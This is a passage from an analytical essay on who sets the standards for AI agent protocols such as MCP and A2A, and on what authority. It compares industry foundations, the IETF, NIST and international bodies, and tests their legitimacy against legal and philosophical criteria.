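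The principle helps less when end users want different things. In the AI Preferences dispute, a reader may want an AI summary of an article, while the freelance journalist who wrote it wants people to visit the page. Both use the web, and RFC 8890 gives no formula for choosing between them. A November 2025 draft in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* listing dealt with how the preferences would affect end users, but it was an individual submission. RFC 8890 is also advice from the IAB, so a working group can neglect it without breaking any rule.

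### What critics say about it

Anyone can take part in the IETF, but influence there is uneven. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019. That share is high but not extraordinary for volunteer work, where a few people usually do much of the writing. Influence is also concentrated in the AI groups. Nottingham wrote RFC 8890, chairs AI Preferences and drafted the use cases for Web Bot Auth. Illyes co-wrote both RFC 9309 and the proposal for attaching preferences to content.

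The more serious complaint is that companies employ people to work on IETF standards full time, and that participants from a handful of companies have proposed many key protocols. Everyone who presented the agentproto plan in Vienna worked for Alibaba, China Mobile, Cisco, Huawei or Nokia. None of these is a platinum member of the AAIF, so moving agent protocols to the IETF might mainly shift influence from AI and cloud companies to telecoms and network companies. The limit of two places per employer on the selection committee reduces any one company's influence over the choice of leaders, but it doesn't affect who can afford to write drafts.

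Civil society groups also face "confrontational working practices" that keep non-profit organisations out, according to critics cited by Bucknall and colleagues. A consumer group with one technology specialist would have to follow a busy, technical mailing list for years and debate people who do this for a living. The Vienna meeting had 1,224 participants on site and 555 online, according to the IETF (2026). Bucknall and colleagues call the IETF technocratic and unrepresentative of the billions of people who depend on its work, but recommend that MCP and the AAIF draw ideas from it without copying it exactly.

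The IETF is also slow by the standards of AI. MCP's maintainers published five versions of their specification in under two years, and A2A went from release to a stable version in 11 months. AI Preferences has already taken longer than A2A did and has not settled its vocabulary. Grace Rachmany asked in Vienna how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework for agents.

Some of this delay is justified, because publishers and AI companies want incompatible things and both can object in the same working group. A faster procedure for AI Preferences would probably have had to overrule one side. MCP's refusal rule has kept the same wording since 2024 without a comparable argument, partly because the people it is meant to protect were not there to object.

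Better procedure would not by itself get a stricter rule into products. According to the IETF minutes, the chairs of the Vienna session acknowledged that a new group could refer to MCP and A2A but "cannot direct" them. If a working group required agents to ask before spending money, the maintainers of both protocols could leave their specifications unchanged, and developers could ignore the rule, as some crawler operators already ignore robots.txt.

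## Governments and the official tests of a fair standards process

Governments can order companies to follow a rule, which no IETF working group can do. For AI agents, the US government has so far chosen to support the protocols that industry writes, mainly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency that doesn't regulate companies.

### The US AI Agent Standards Initiative

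The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the initiative aims to build public trust in agents and help them work together smoothly, "while cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". NIST supports industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, encourages open-source protocols, and researches agent security and identity. Its guidelines are voluntary. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) adds that the US National Science Foundation invests in open-source projects that include agent protocols.

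NIST had already asked for comments on agent security in January. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists among the most common requests guidance specific to agents, narrowly limited credentials, monitoring that allows actions to be undone, and human oversight that depends on risk. The last request resembles Ou's argument for asking people only about risky tool calls. NIST published its own account of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), in May.

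A second project deals with identity and authorisation. If an employee tells an agent to rearrange next week's meetings, the company's systems need to distinguish the agent from the employee, work out what the employee has allowed it to do, and record which of them moved each meeting. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, list six standards that could help, starting with MCP and then OAuth, the login standard MCP relies on. They also ask how to tie an agent's identity to that of the person who approves its actions and how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, two questions that MCP and A2A leave largely open.

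The project covers agents inside companies and public agencies. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, although a later phase could cover agents that deal with the public. It therefore doesn't currently cover a traveller whose assistant books a flight through an unfamiliar company's agent. NIST plans to produce a practice guide describing an example system that it builds from commercial products.

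*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. By mid-November, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, offered a summary of the comments and a collection of resources, but still described the work as a "potential" project. NIST has also published two blog posts on the subject, the second being *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, including agents, and invited comments until 18 December. None of these documents obliges companies to do anything.

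The first blog post, NIST's *Back to the Future*, deals most directly with conduct. It warns that relying too much on human approval carries "a severe risk of consent fatigue", and compares this to an attack in which criminals send login prompts until the victim approves one. One remedy it mentions is having a person approve a plan of the agent's actions in advance. The post acknowledges that there may be no standard for this problem, and cites MCP's warning against using elicitation to collect sensitive information as an example of emerging good practice. A government agency is therefore pointing companies to a conduct rule that MCP's maintainers wrote.

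Voluntary guidance like this can later become binding in practice. The law firm Pillsbury advised financial institutions to take part early because the resulting standards could influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions. If NIST's guide assumed the use of MCP, and a bank's supervisor came to expect the bank to follow the guide, the bank could find MCP hard to avoid. NIST would have little say over the protocol's later development because it is only an associate member of the AAIF and has no vote.

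### Work at the ITU, at ISO and in China

Other public and international bodies are working on agents. Bucknall and colleagues mention three, and the table adds who makes the decisions in each.

| Body | Work on agents | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Voluntary guidance on security and identity | NIST officials, after public comment |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency | Has started to write standards for agents | Member states. Companies can join and help approve technical standards, but only governments approve those with regulatory implications |
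| International Organization for Standardization (ISO), with its electrical counterpart, the IEC | Their joint AI committee writes standards that are relevant to agents but not specifically about them | National standards bodies, with one vote each. A draft needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under a government ministry | Has started to write standards for agents | Companies and institutes help with drafting, but state authorities approve national standards |

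Both private bodies and government agencies vote at ISO. The US member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, while China's is a state agency. At the ITU, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

Both bodies still give countries without a large AI company a formal say, which the AAIF does not. But their standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law, so the ITU could finish a standard for agents that developers then ignore. Even in China, where a state institute is writing its own standards, Huawei has built its assistant's connections on A2A.

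### The American and international tests

Public authorities have also developed ways to judge standards bodies they don't control. In the United States, a 1995 law tells federal agencies to use technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" where practical, instead of inventing their own. Circular A-119, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, defines such a body by its openness, balance, due process, appeals process and consensus. The circular guides agencies in choosing standards but doesn't license standards bodies, and agencies may also use standards from private bodies that lack these attributes.

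The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a similar list for a different purpose. Its members have to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. This gives a standard real power over trade, so in 2000 a WTO committee adopted six principles for developing one:

- transparency
- openness
- impartiality and consensus
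- effectiveness and relevance
- coherence with the work of other bodies
- attention to the needs of developing countries

In 2012, the WTO's Appellate Body applied the openness principle in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. It ruled that the parties to an international dolphin agreement were not an international standards body under WTO rules, because other countries could join only by invitation.

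MCP does well on effectiveness because many developers use it. A2A's merger with IBM's protocol improved coherence. Openness is more doubtful, because MCP's leaders choose who joins them and the AAIF's platinum tier is full. A government body from a developing country can become an AAIF associate for free, but it gets no vote.

### Applying the US test to MCP and the AAIF

The circular's requirements, paraphrased here from its 2016 version, apply mainly to MCP because the AAIF leaves the specification to the MCP project. The foundation's rules matter where they affect who has influence.

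| Attribute | What the circular requires | Rules at MCP and the AAIF | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties have a meaningful opportunity to take part, without discrimination and under transparent procedures | Anyone can write a SEP, but a maintainer has to sponsor it | Partly met |
| Balance | A broad range of parties is involved and no single interest dominates | MCP's eight decision-makers all work for platinum members, which are also entitled to eight of the nine AAIF board seats | Probably not met |
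| Due process | Procedures are public, people have notice and time to object, and conflicts get an impartial hearing | Procedures and most discussions are public, but Bucknall and colleagues found no conflict-of-interest policy at the AAIF | Partly met |
| Appeals | Someone impartial handles procedural appeals | The author of a SEP can appeal from a working group's leader to the core maintainers, but not beyond MCP's own leadership | Partly met |
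| Consensus | There is general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections | Core maintainers vote, and either lead maintainer can veto the result | Unclear |

Whether the process counts as open depends on how sponsorship works in practice. The written rule treats everyone alike, and even a GitHub employee waited more than two months for a sponsor. A researcher could test whether outsiders do worse by comparing how often proposals from consumer groups, small companies and platinum members find sponsors, and how long each group waits.

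The AAIF's board looks balanced if each company counts as a separate interest, but much less so if all companies that sell AI agents count as one. ANSI, which accredits American standards developers, groups participants by kind of interest, such as producer or user. Under its usual benchmark, no group should hold more than a third of the places on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on other committees. If MCP's leadership followed that benchmark, people from companies that make agents could fill at most two of its eight places if MCP counted as a safety standard, and four if it did not. Bloomberg, which is mainly a customer for AI models, makes the AAIF's board slightly more varied, but it is only one of eight platinum members, so the board still looks much less balanced when companies that sell agents are grouped together.

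MCP is stronger on due process than on balance because of its records, but the time it allows for comments is a weak point. It guarantees only five days for comments on a change to its governance rules, and it is unclear how long an ordinary SEP must stay open before a vote. The WTO's code of good practice for standards bodies sets a minimum of 60 days for comments on a draft standard. A small charity could probably read a proposal and consult its members in 60 days, but would struggle to do so in five.

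The appeals requirement covers only complaints about procedure. OX Security's complaint that Anthropic had made the wrong decision about local servers would not qualify. A complaint that Anthropic had settled a question for the whole protocol without a SEP or a public vote might qualify, but MCP has nobody outside its leadership to hear it.

Voting by MCP's core maintainers can be consistent with consensus, since many accredited standards bodies vote too. The lead maintainers' veto is harder to reconcile with consensus, but it is unclear how often they have used it. If they almost never do, MCP may work by general agreement in practice.

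MCP's weakness on the balance requirement is probably enough to keep it from being a voluntary consensus standard under the circular. Federal agencies can still use it, but the legal preference would favour a rival that met the test, if one existed. Booth and colleagues put MCP first on their list without discussing how its maintainers make decisions. NIST may have had little choice, since a guide that left out the protocol most companies use would help few of them.

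### American rulings on the abuse of standards

US courts have dealt with companies using a private standards body against a competitor. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water fell too low. Hydrolevel's version worked with a short delay. An executive of the dominant manufacturer was vice-chair of the society's subcommittee on the relevant part of its boiler code. The executive and the subcommittee's chair helped write a letter asking the society about such delays. The chair then drafted the society's reply, which implied that devices with a delay were unsafe. The manufacturer's sales staff used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

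The Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The volunteers had appeared to act with the society's authority, and the Court reasoned that liability would encourage the society to prevent such abuse.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a 1980 vote at the National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose electrical code many states and cities adopt as law. The members were deciding whether to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. The companies had followed the letter of the association's rules. Allied Tube, one of them, argued that it was immune from antitrust law, as companies generally are when they lobby a government. The Supreme Court disagreed, because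 the association was private and its members included companies with a financial interest in the outcome.

MCP's structure protects it better from the second kind of abuse than from the first. A company can't recruit 230 voters, because the lead maintainers choose who votes. But if a maintainer declared that a competitor's product did not comply with MCP, customers might well take that as the project's official position, as Hydrolevel's customers did with the society's letter. It is uncertain whether a court would treat the maintainer as acting for MCP, for the Linux Foundation or only for themselves.

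A 2004 US law connects these rulings to Circular A-119. A company that wins an antitrust case can normally recover three times its losses. A standards body that loses such a case pays only the actual losses if it has notified the authorities of its work and its procedures have the circular's five attributes. The companies that take part in its work don't get this protection. MCP's weaknesses in appeals and balance could therefore make losing a lawsuit more expensive, although the Linux Foundation might be able to rely on separate rules for joint ventures.

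Antitrust law protects users less than it protects competitors. A competitor could sue if MCP's leaders wrote a rule to exclude its product. A user whose agent sent a private email without asking would have a much harder case, because a weak refusal rule that suits every company doesn't shut any of them out of the market.

### When private standards become part of EU law

The European Union gives some private standards a formal place in its law. The European Commission asks a recognised European standards body to write a standard that supports a particular law, then publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, though companies can comply in other ways.

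In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder sued the company that supplied crushed stone for a Dublin youth centre after the building's floors and ceilings cracked. The case depended partly on a European standard for such stone. The EU's Court of Justice held that the standard formed part of EU law, so the Court could interpret it even though a private organisation had written it. The Court relied heavily on the Commission's role in requesting the standard, supervising the work and publishing a reference to it.

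Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused because of copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the Court held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to be able to read the law that applies to them.

Neither ruling covers MCP, which anyone can already read and which the Commission did not request. But the Commission has asked European standards bodies to write standards for the EU AI Act. If one of those standards copied MCP's wording on refusal and the Commission published a reference to the standard, the Court of Justice could decide whether giving a person two seconds to press a stop button counts as the "ability to deny" a tool call. MCP's lead maintainers would still control the protocol, but they could not overrule the Court's interpretation of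 the European standard.

### What public authority offers and costs

A legislature can turn a recommendation into a duty and set a penalty for ignoring it. In a democracy, voters can replace the people who made the rule. Neither is possible with MCP's refusal rule. A government can also act for people who will never write a SEP, such as a pensioner whose savings an agent can reach, or a user's friend whose phone number the agent gives away.

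One drawback is that the process is slow. In January 2021, Congress asked NIST for a framework for managing AI risks, and NIST published it in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. The work on agent identity has been quicker, but nine months after the concept paper, it had not moved past comments and preparatory material. In those nine months, MCP's maintainers published the largest revision of their protocol.

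Government priorities can also change abruptly. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes how an executive order from President Biden directed NIST to develop guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI, and how the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. In 2026 another executive order renamed AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) follows that change at NASA. NIST's project pages now refer to "SI agents", and the centre behind the agent initiative has a new name. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Elected leaders are entitled to direct an agency, but a standard for AI agents may need to last longer than one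 administration.

A government also answers, at most, to its own people. The US initiative puts American interests first by aiming for dominance, and FDD's *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), a think tank's policy brief, presents that aim as part of the rivalry with China. Someone in Kenya whose bank uses MCP has no vote in Washington. The ITU would give Kenya's government a vote, but it would also give one to governments that don't hold free elections. Those governments might favour rules that tie every agent's action to a named person. Such a rule would help fraud victims identify who was responsible, but it would also help the police find out what a journalist's agent had been reading.

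Critics of government standards often cite OSI, the officially backed network model that lost to TCP/IP. National delegations spent several years negotiating complete specifications before anyone had working products. Bucknall and colleagues explain that reconciling so many interests made the specifications extremely complex, so it was hard to get different manufacturers' products to work together.

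The US government tried to help OSI through its purchasing. Under a NIST standard, federal agencies were supposed to require OSI in new network equipment from August 1990. But the growth of the World Wide Web after 1993 made TCP/IP practically impossible to replace, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. A few parts of OSI survived, including the format for the digital certificates that secure websites use today.

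TCP/IP was also a government project, so OSI's failure is weaker evidence against public authority than it first appears. The US Department of Defense paid for TCP/IP's development and ran ARPANET, the network on which it spread. On 1 January 1983, ARPANET permanently dropped the older protocol, and computers had to use TCP/IP to stay connected. The mandated switch succeeded because the department controlled the network and TCP/IP already worked. No government has similar control over the computers that run AI agents.

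The later requirement for federal websites to use HTTPS also succeeded, and it is closer to what a government could do now. The US government took a protocol that engineers had already tested and required it on its own sites. Similarly, an agency could refuse to buy any agent that spends money without a person's approval, and leave MCP's message format alone. Suppliers that wanted the contract would have to build the approval step, and some might keep it in the versions they sell to everyone else. A legislature would have to pass a law to guarantee the same protection to people using agents at home.

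## Does voluntary adoption give a standard-setter authority?

A law that made agents get approval before spending money would bind companies that disliked it. MCP binds nobody, and the strongest argument for letting companies write the agent protocols starts from that fact:

1. Nobody forces a company to adopt MCP or A2A.
2. A company that adopts one consents to its terms.
3. A company that comes to dislike the terms can leave, or can copy the text under its open licence and change it.
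4. The people who write the protocol therefore rule nobody, so they need no right to rule.

On this view, MCP's maintainers are like a cookbook writer, whom nobody expects to be elected even if thousands of kitchens follow the recipes. The second step of the argument is an old one. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, bases the case for government by consensus on the Roman-law maxim *volenti non fit iniuria*, which means that people who consented to something can't claim damages for it.

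Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that the maintainers don't need authority, not that they have it. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) holds that people have reasons to follow a legitimate institution's rules whatever they think of each rule's content. Someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has such a reason, but the maker of a host application doesn't, because they are free to ignore MCP's refusal rule. A defender of vendor bodies can argue that adopters have agreed to obey or that they remain free to ignore the text, but each claim weakens the other. Since the specification leaves developers free, the better version of the argument is that nobody has authority over anyone.

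### How free the choice to adopt is

When OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, it had enough users and engineers to promote its own format instead, so its consent was real. But if more and more travellers book guesthouses through AI assistants that use MCP, a five-person booking company would lose those travellers if it refused to build an MCP server.

Buchanan and Keohane describe the same problem for a weak democracy deciding whether to join the World Trade Organization. It may legally stay out, but doing so would put it at a serious disadvantage, and consent can justify power only if it is substantially voluntary. They accept that people may reasonably disagree about how voluntary it must be.

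Every business faces pressure of this kind, and the pressure to adopt MCP doesn't by itself wrong the booking company. A café that refuses bank cards loses customers, but few people would say that the card companies govern it. Still, when a company adopts MCP under this pressure, its adoption shows that travellers use assistants and very little about whether the company approves of MCP's rules or of the people who write them.

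Adopters may also have consented to less than the argument assumes, since a developer can build on an SDK without reading the conduct rules. The text changes too, so a company that adopted MCP in November 2025 hadn't seen the July 2026 revision. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar point about government officials, whose later decisions can't all rest on a very general consent the public once gave.

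Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, distinguish four ways in which product standards come about. In one, private companies develop competing specifications and the market selects a winner, as it did with Microsoft Windows and Blu-ray. In another, a broad range of interested parties cooperate in a private organisation that they recognise as the proper forum. MCP took the first route and was already winning before the AAIF existed, although the AAIF's talk of neutrality and community suggests the second. MCP's early adopters chose a product, so their choice can't count as support for the board and committee that came later.

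### What leaving costs

Suppose a booking company earns €1,000 a month through each of 20 assistants, all of which use MCP. The company would prefer a rival protocol with a stricter rule on consent, but only one of the assistants also supports that protocol. If the company switched, it would lose €19,000 of the €20,000 it earns through the assistants each month. If it supported both protocols, it would pay for a second implementation and reach no new customers, because it can already reach all 20 assistants through MCP. Other booking companies face the same choice, so they might all stay with MCP even if they would all prefer the rival.

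Even strong backing may not solve this problem. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of IPv6, which the IETF standardised in 1998 to replace the internet's existing addressing system. It still serves only about half of internet users, because it isn't compatible with the old system and early adopters had to bear the cost. DNSSEC, which lets computers check that an address from the internet's directory of names is genuine, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%. The standards body wanted both changes. Replacing MCP against its leaders' wishes would be harder, with many of the likely backers already committed to MCP.

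Threatening to leave is more useful than leaving, but only for some companies. If Google or OpenAI threatened to drop MCP, its maintainers would have to listen, because many developers build servers to reach those companies' users. The maintainers would probably never hear of a threat from the booking company. The freedom to leave therefore gives influence over the maintainers mainly to companies that already have seats in the foundation.

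A host can depart from conduct rules more easily than from formats, because it can still use every existing server. Its maker can therefore adopt a stricter rule or, just as easily, no rule at all. If the maker drops the refusal rule, the person using the host can't restore it.

### People who never chose the protocol

The Roman maxim applies only to people who consented. Someone who uses an assistant at home chose it, though probably not for its protocols, and may find that its competitors use the same ones. An employee whose company connects an agent to the office email didn't even choose the agent, which may read what she told a colleague about her illness. A website owner gets visits from agents whose makers follow rules she had no part in writing. A friend whose phone number is in a user's address book has no dealings with any of the companies.

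Scharpf describes a similar mismatch between the people who decide and the people who live with the result. German voters could be said to have authorised their central bank's interest rates, but those rates could also put people out of work in France, where no voter had authorised them. The French government could at least take the matter up with Germany, whereas the employee's trade union, if there is one, has no standing in MCP. Bucknall and colleagues criticise the argument that unhappy contributors can leave because it assumes that only contributors have a valid interest in how MCP is run.

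The best answer is that ordinary products affect outsiders all the time, and protecting them is the law's job. Car makers, for example, don't give pedestrians seats on their boards. Buchanan and Keohane themselves warn against "duty dumping", assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and nobody else is doing the work. MCP's maintainers could reasonably ask why a message format should have to guarantee privacy at work.

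Even if a standard-setter shouldn't have to protect the employee, someone may still be making decisions for her, which the consent argument was supposed to rule out. People tolerate car makers' freedom partly because legislators set speed limits and vehicle safety rules. Privacy and consumer law cover some of what agents do, but the US government's work on agents consists of voluntary guidance. Where no law applies, the protocol's recommendations and each company's product team determine how much say the employee has.

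### The argument from competence

Another defence, which doesn't rely on consent, holds that the people who build and run agents know best how the protocols should work, and that good results justify their decisions. Democracies accept similar arguments for central banks and courts, whose members voters often don't choose.

In *Problem Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2006) warns against equating output legitimacy with "output satisfaction". People most need a justification when a decision goes against them, so pointing to popular decisions is not enough. The justification has to come from features of the institution that generally keep it working for the common interest, such as independent courts, divided powers and officials who answer to voters. The popularity of MCP's message format shows that its designers made good choices, but it can't show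 that they would choose well when their employers' interests conflicted with the common interest.

Central banks also work under laws that specify their purposes, and a legislature can reverse their choices or end their independence. A legislature could also override MCP's conduct rules by passing a law, which gives the competence argument some support, but no legislature set the purposes that MCP's maintainers work to.

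The competence of MCP's maintainers also depends on the question. They know better than any parliament whether a client can safely resend a failed request, and they can estimate how many extra questions users would face under a stricter refusal rule. But whether those interruptions are worth enduring to prevent a smaller number of harmful deletions depends on what people value, and an engineer's opinion on that deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

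Good results might make up for the pensioner's lack of a say. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), allows that strong results can offset weak participation, and the reverse, though Scharpf doubts that either can fully replace the other. Schmidt's more distinctive claim is that good procedure earns an institution little credit and won't rescue a bad policy, but corrupt, biased or incompetent procedure can discredit everything else. Her examples include the European Commission under Jacques Santer. It had negotiated successfully in the run-up to the euro, but scandals over nepotism and contracts, including one for a commissioner's dentist, overshadowed that work.

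Suppose an MCP maintainer rejects a security proposal for sound technical reasons, and outsiders later learn that the proposal would have hurt a product of the maintainer's employer. They would doubt the decision even though it was right, and wonder whether the public comments on the proposal had ever mattered. A rule requiring the maintainer to declare the conflict would have prevented much of this distrust with almost no effort.

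Schmidt's claim is largely about public perceptions, so it carries less weight here. Most people have never heard of MCP, so a scandal could hardly destroy their trust in it. A flawed process can also produce a good rule. But procedure matters regardless of public opinion, because most people can't judge a technical decision on its merits, and a fair process is some of the best evidence they can get that it was sound. If the maintainers decide in private and publish no reasons, people lack that evidence even when the decision is correct.

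### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan, a philosopher, and Keohane, a political scientist, wanted a way to judge bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. They rejected the view that an institution is legitimate whenever states have agreed to it, since many states abuse their own citizens. They also rejected the demand for global democracy, because no worldwide public or electoral system exists to support it. Their standard requires more than mutual benefit but less than justice. If an institution meets it but has flaws, critics should try to reform the institution rather than reject it.

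The standard begins with a presumption that the institution has the continuing consent of democratic states. The AAIF does badly on this criterion because no state created it, and the US government's encouragement of open protocols falls well short of consent to this foundation's rules. The standard was also designed for a different kind of body. But Keohane later adapted it to situations without strong government or a genuine democratic public. That fairly describes the setting in which MCP's maintainers work, so the other criteria are still worth applying.

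Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution doesn't persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery. Neither the AAIF nor its protocols come close to injustice of this kind. Buchanan and Keohane deliberately chose a low standard because people disagree about what justice requires, and they expect the standard to rise as agreement grows. Their short list of rights doesn't include privacy, the interest that agents most obviously threaten.

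An institution meets the standard of comparative benefit if it provides something people couldn't get without it, and if no feasible alternative would do much better without an excessively difficult transition. A common message format easily meets this standard, because a competing foundation would have to provide much greater benefits to justify making tens of thousands of servers change. The conduct rules add less, because most companies that ask for approval had their own reasons to do so. MCP could also improve its arrangements with little disruption. For example, it could let its core maintainers remove a lead, as PyTorch does, without changing any messages. Buchanan and Keohane say that an institution which steadfastly refuses such improvements gives people reason to doubt its leaders' competence or commitment.

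Integrity concerns the gap between what an institution says and what it does. Their examples are severe. Under the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq, more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the oversight bodies didn't follow the prescribed procedures. In the 1990s the IMF repeatedly relaxed its conditions for borrowers with powerful patrons. Nobody has shown anything comparable at the AAIF, where the gaps are between how its governance is described and how it is designed. The chair of its board said that electing a single gold representative strengthened "inclusive, community-driven governance", but Bucknall and colleagues point out that comparable foundations give their members much more representation. The AAIF publishes its seat rules, so anyone can check the description against them. It would be more damaging if maintainers routinely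 found sponsors for platinum members' proposals and left others waiting, a pattern like the IMF's.

Buchanan and Keohane put most weight on openness to outside challenge. Outsiders need enough information to check whether an institution meets the other criteria, and its leaders should publicly justify their more important decisions. When leaders refuse to provide either, outsiders may infer that the institution doesn't meet those criteria.

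Outsiders can inspect most of MCP. Researchers could read the source code of dozens of hosts, and they found that nearly all ignored the destructive label. Others compared the foundation's charter with those of its sister bodies. Such work also has an effect before anyone publishes it, because insiders can't predict what scattered critics might piece together. But Anthropic didn't publish a full account of its reasoning when it answered OX Security, a case in which outsiders especially needed one.

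The standard requires both information and the ability to contest whom the institution answers to. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its largest donors, but that this did little for the people its policies affected. The AAIF's board is similarly accountable to the companies that appoint it. An outsider can criticise that arrangement in public, but only the two lead maintainers can propose an amendment to MCP's governance rules. By this standard, MCP has a strong claim to set message formats and a much weaker one to settle questions of conduct.

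### Who wins inside private bodies

More open membership might not be enough to correct this. Büthe and Mattli studied the International Accounting Standards Board, ISO and the IEC, three private bodies whose standards apply worldwide. They surveyed more than 2,000 companies and held over 200 interviews. According to their summary, *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), the winners were those who learned early what was on the agenda and then presented a united position. American interests tended to prevail in accounting standards and European interests in product standards, because each side's national organisations were better suited to that field.

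A company that employs an MCP maintainer can hear about a change while it is still an idea, and can give its staff a common position. Ordinary users of AI agents lack both advantages. They are scattered and want different things, and nobody collects their views. Büthe and Mattli note that non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented in standards bodies, even where the process is open in principle.

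The best reply is that they studied organisations with no serious competitor, whereas MCP had to win its users. A company whose protocol might lose has a reason to please people who have no part in writing it. This probably did make MCP better in its first year. The argument is weaker now that competitors back the same protocol and both MCP and A2A belong to one foundation, because MCP's maintainers are increasingly in a position like that of ISO's committees. Another reply is that MCP's written proposals are public, so a federation of consumer groups could follow them and agree on a common position. That would help, but somebody would have to pay for the work.

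David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker are more suspicious of openness itself. In a passage that Bucknall and colleagues quote, they argue that some companies use "open" AI to entrench their dominance, setting the standards of development while unpaid contributors do part of the work. Anthropic's donation of MCP partly fits this description. Volunteers improve MCP, and the donation made the protocol more attractive to competitors without reducing the lead maintainers' powers.

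But a company's motive doesn't determine who benefits. OpenAI and Google can use MCP without paying Anthropic, and so can a student building a server. If openness also benefits everyone else, the donor's gain is no reason to object to it. The argument from motive is a stronger objection to the claim that adoption amounts to consent. If a company gives a protocol away so that it will become the norm, wide adoption shows that the strategy worked, but not that the adopters endorsed the company's authority.

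The philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that rules are legitimate only if everyone affected can take a meaningful part in an honest discussion of them. Critics had dismissed this as impossible in practice. In *Habermas@discourse.net*, Froomkin (2003) argued that the IETF came close enough to serve as a working example, and that its existence makes less participatory bodies harder to defend. His argument greatly weakens a possible defence of MCP, that nobody runs a fairer process at this scale.

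Froomkin distinguishes the IETF's "negotiated consensus", reached through discussions open to anyone with the capacity and stamina to join, from "market consensus", which forms when many people adopt a product. In a third category, delegation, others carry out the decisions of a trusted individual or small committee. MCP combines market consensus with delegation. MCP also has public discussions, but its core maintainers and leads can decide without reaching agreement in them.

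The example has limits, some of which Froomkin discusses. One objection is that the IETF was too male and too dependent on English to count as the best practical discussion. In a later post, Froomkin claims only that the IETF achieved the ideal "at least at times", and acknowledges that its participants had similar languages and professions. Engineers who share a background may agree more easily than a bank, a publisher and a disability group. According to CircleID's *Interview with Michael Froomkin*, Froomkin also rejects the objection that consensus fails when large sums are at stake and interests clash. The unfinished AI Preferences work, which sets publishers against AI companies, is a difficult test of that optimism. Even if that group never agrees, MCP could still copy the IETF's duty to answer objections.

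### Whether different rules need different authority

Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance quoted by Bucknall and colleagues, argues that it matters who sets technical standards, and how, if those standards involve decisions of public interest. But most of MCP's text involves no such decision. The punctuation allowed in a tool's name, for example, doesn't need a public vote.

Scharpf distinguishes the cases by how much a rule threatens interests that people care about, such as their life, liberty or property. The greater the threat, the stronger the justification the rule needs. Buchanan and Keohane say that a pure coordination rule, such as which side of the road to drive on, raises no question of legitimacy. Büthe and Mattli recall a great fire in Baltimore, where crews from as far away as New York had to stand by because their hoses didn't fit the city's hydrants. Almost any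 common connector would have worked, and residents probably wouldn't have cared who chose it.

Rules in agent protocols fall along this range:

| Kind of rule | Example | Where people's interests differ | Authority it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message format | How to spell a tool's name | Hardly at all, since any workable common choice helps | Competent designers and wide adoption |
| Security duty | Who checks the command that starts a local server | Everyone wants safety, but they disagree about who should do the work | Expert judgment, with published reasons, safeguards against conflicts of interest and an independent appeal |
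| Consent or disclosure | When an agent must ask, and what it must reveal | People want different results | A decision by people who answer to those affected, such as a legislature |

Voluntary adoption comes close to giving a standard-setter enough authority over a message format. A bad format mostly hurts the developers who use it, and they notice quickly and complain to the maintainers. Authority over security duties is harder to justify this way, because the maintainers' employers may have to pay for a stricter rule, and users may learn that a rule is weak only after an attack. The maintainers' expertise is indispensable for identifying the safest design, but it doesn't settle who should pay for it.

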